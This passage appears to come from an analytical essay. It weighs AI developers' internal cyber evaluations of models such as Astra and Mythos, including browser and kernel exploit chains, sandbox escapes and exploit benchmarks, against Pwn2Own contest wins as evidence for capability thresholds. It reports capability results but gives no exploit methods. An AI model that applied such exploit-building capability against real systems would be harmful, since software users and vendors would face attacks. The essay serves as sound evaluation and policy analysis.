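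The experts then found that this build of the browser lacked some of the protections in the version people use. They asked Astra to adapt its exploit to the official stable release, which took another 12 hours. At Pwn2Own, ZDI installs the target, which would have avoided this problem. The experts' request was probably not much of a hint, since it changed the goal and not the method. Still, it told Astra that its first exploit wasn't good enough, so under strict test rules it would count as human intervention.

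In a second test, Astra attacked the kernel of a hardened operating system and went from an ordinary account to full control within 12 hours. OpenAI's announcement of 1 September describes a chain of several flaws, but its system card reports that Astra found several flaws and used one in the finished exploit. The two documents may describe different attempts, but only the exploit described in the announcement would show that Astra built a chain.

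These tests resemble Pwn2Own in that Astra attacked real software with previously unknown flaws, and OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's maintainers. But OpenAI's own staff judged the results, and the company didn't publish the number of runs or the names of the products. Outsiders therefore can't calculate a success rate or repeat the tests on the same targets.

Two products are also too few to count as "many". OpenAI had other evidence, including an internal test called Sandbox Bench, in which Astra broke 10 of 22 targets and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, broke one. All but one of the vulnerabilities in that test were zero-days. However, OpenAI says other layers of defence would contain a failure of the targeted software.

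Irregular's results are less favourable to the finding. Its testers saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra's browser exploit worked with the browser's sandbox turned off. These results don't necessarily contradict OpenAI's browser test, because Irregular used different targets and gave Astra no access to the public internet.

The framework allows for such mixed evidence by calling for "holistic judgment" on everything available and treating any one test as a lower limit on what a model can do. No single result decides the matter, so outsiders have to trust OpenAI's judgement. There is some reason to trust it here, because the finding delayed parts of Astra's development and release, although it also advertised how powerful the model was.

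OpenAI's public wording was looser than its framework. Its vice president of research, Amelia Glaese, told reporters that Astra could find and exploit flaws "without a person guiding each step", according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). A system that needed one expert hint a day would fit that description but fail the framework's condition of no human intervention.

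### Anthropic's tests of its Mythos models

In April, Anthropic described new browser flaws that Mythos Preview had found and exploited with all the target's defences switched on, but it gave few details because vendors had not yet fixed the flaws. It has also published results on known browser flaws, which are easier to count and compare.

In one of those tests, Mythos Preview wrote 181 working exploits for flaws in the JavaScript engine of Firefox 147. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, had written two in several hundred attempts. Anthropic cautioned at the time that Opus's exploit worked only in a test environment without some of a modern browser's protections, and that Opus wasn't yet writing full chains.

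Another benchmark, ExploitGym, covers 898 known flaws in a wide range of software, including Chrome's JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of them, with two hours for each flaw and the optional protections turned off. It ran code on 69 more by exploiting a different flaw from the one assigned. Those 69 would count in a contest if the flaws it used were new, but they can't count in a benchmark that measures work on a particular flaw.

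The table compares these tests with a contest win.

| Result | New flaws? | Browser sandbox on? | Number of attempts published? | Who outside the developer checked the exploit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pwn2Own Chrome sandbox-escape win | Yes | Yes | No | ZDI and Google |
| Astra, unnamed browser | Yes | Yes | No | Nobody named |
| Mythos Preview, browser chain to the kernel | Yes | Yes | No | Nobody named |
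| Mythos Preview, Firefox 147 | No | No | Yes | Nobody named |
| Mythos Preview, ExploitBench | No | No | Yes | The benchmark's authors |

ExploitBench comes closest to a contest's standard of outside checking. Anthropic ran the tests itself but gave the results and transcripts to the benchmark's authors, who verified them.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that they have the strongest overall cyber abilities of any models Anthropic has released. Fable 5.1 is the same model as Mythos 5.1 with stricter safeguards. The card covers Firefox 147, ExploitBench and ExploitGym in a chapter on cyber tests, separate from the evaluations under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Those evaluations cover chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and the risk that the model acts against its developer's intentions. The exploit results therefore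 don't lead to a formal finding like OpenAI's Critical level, though Anthropic limited access to Mythos because of its cyber abilities.

### Whether a threshold finding needs a contest win

OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level without entering it in a contest, so a win isn't necessary for that rating. A win isn't sufficient either, because a Chrome win involves a single product, while OpenAI's definition requires many products, and the contest doesn't establish that the AI worked alone.

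OpenAI had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind XBOW's $250,000 Chrome chain, at the High level. The chain is consistent with that rating, because XBOW's experts directed the work and the Critical level excludes human intervention. If XBOW's logs had shown that the model did all the work itself, OpenAI would have had a good reason to test the model again, though one chain would still not have met the Critical level's requirement of many systems.

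Supporters of public contests can fairly object that AI developers choose most of the evidence about their own models. At Pwn2Own, the organiser sets up the target, so the AI developer can't quietly replace the current browser with an easier build. The vendor examines the flaws, and a failure on stage is public. Someone who distrusts the developer may find one such win more convincing than a long report about unnamed products.

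The main argument against relying on contests is their timing. OpenAI first warned about Astra on 7 August and began releasing it on 3 September. The next Pwn2Own started on 6 October, and its targets were phones, household devices and AI tools, so it had no category for a desktop Chrome exploit. If a developer had waited for a contest result before adding safeguards, it would have trained and released the model without them.

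Contests also reward showy results. A laboratory has more to gain from exploiting one famous browser than from carefully recording its results on 40 targets. It also has a reason to hold back a serious flaw until the contest instead of reporting it immediately, which leaves users exposed in the meantime.

The timing argument seems decisive for a developer that must choose safeguards while still training a model. It needs private tests, preferably checked by outsiders. A contest result is more useful later, as a check on the developer's judgement. For example, a company might declare that its released model can't build full chains without help. If a team then won the Chrome prize with that model, and the logs showed no human help, the company's assessment would be wrong, even if many internal tests had supported it.
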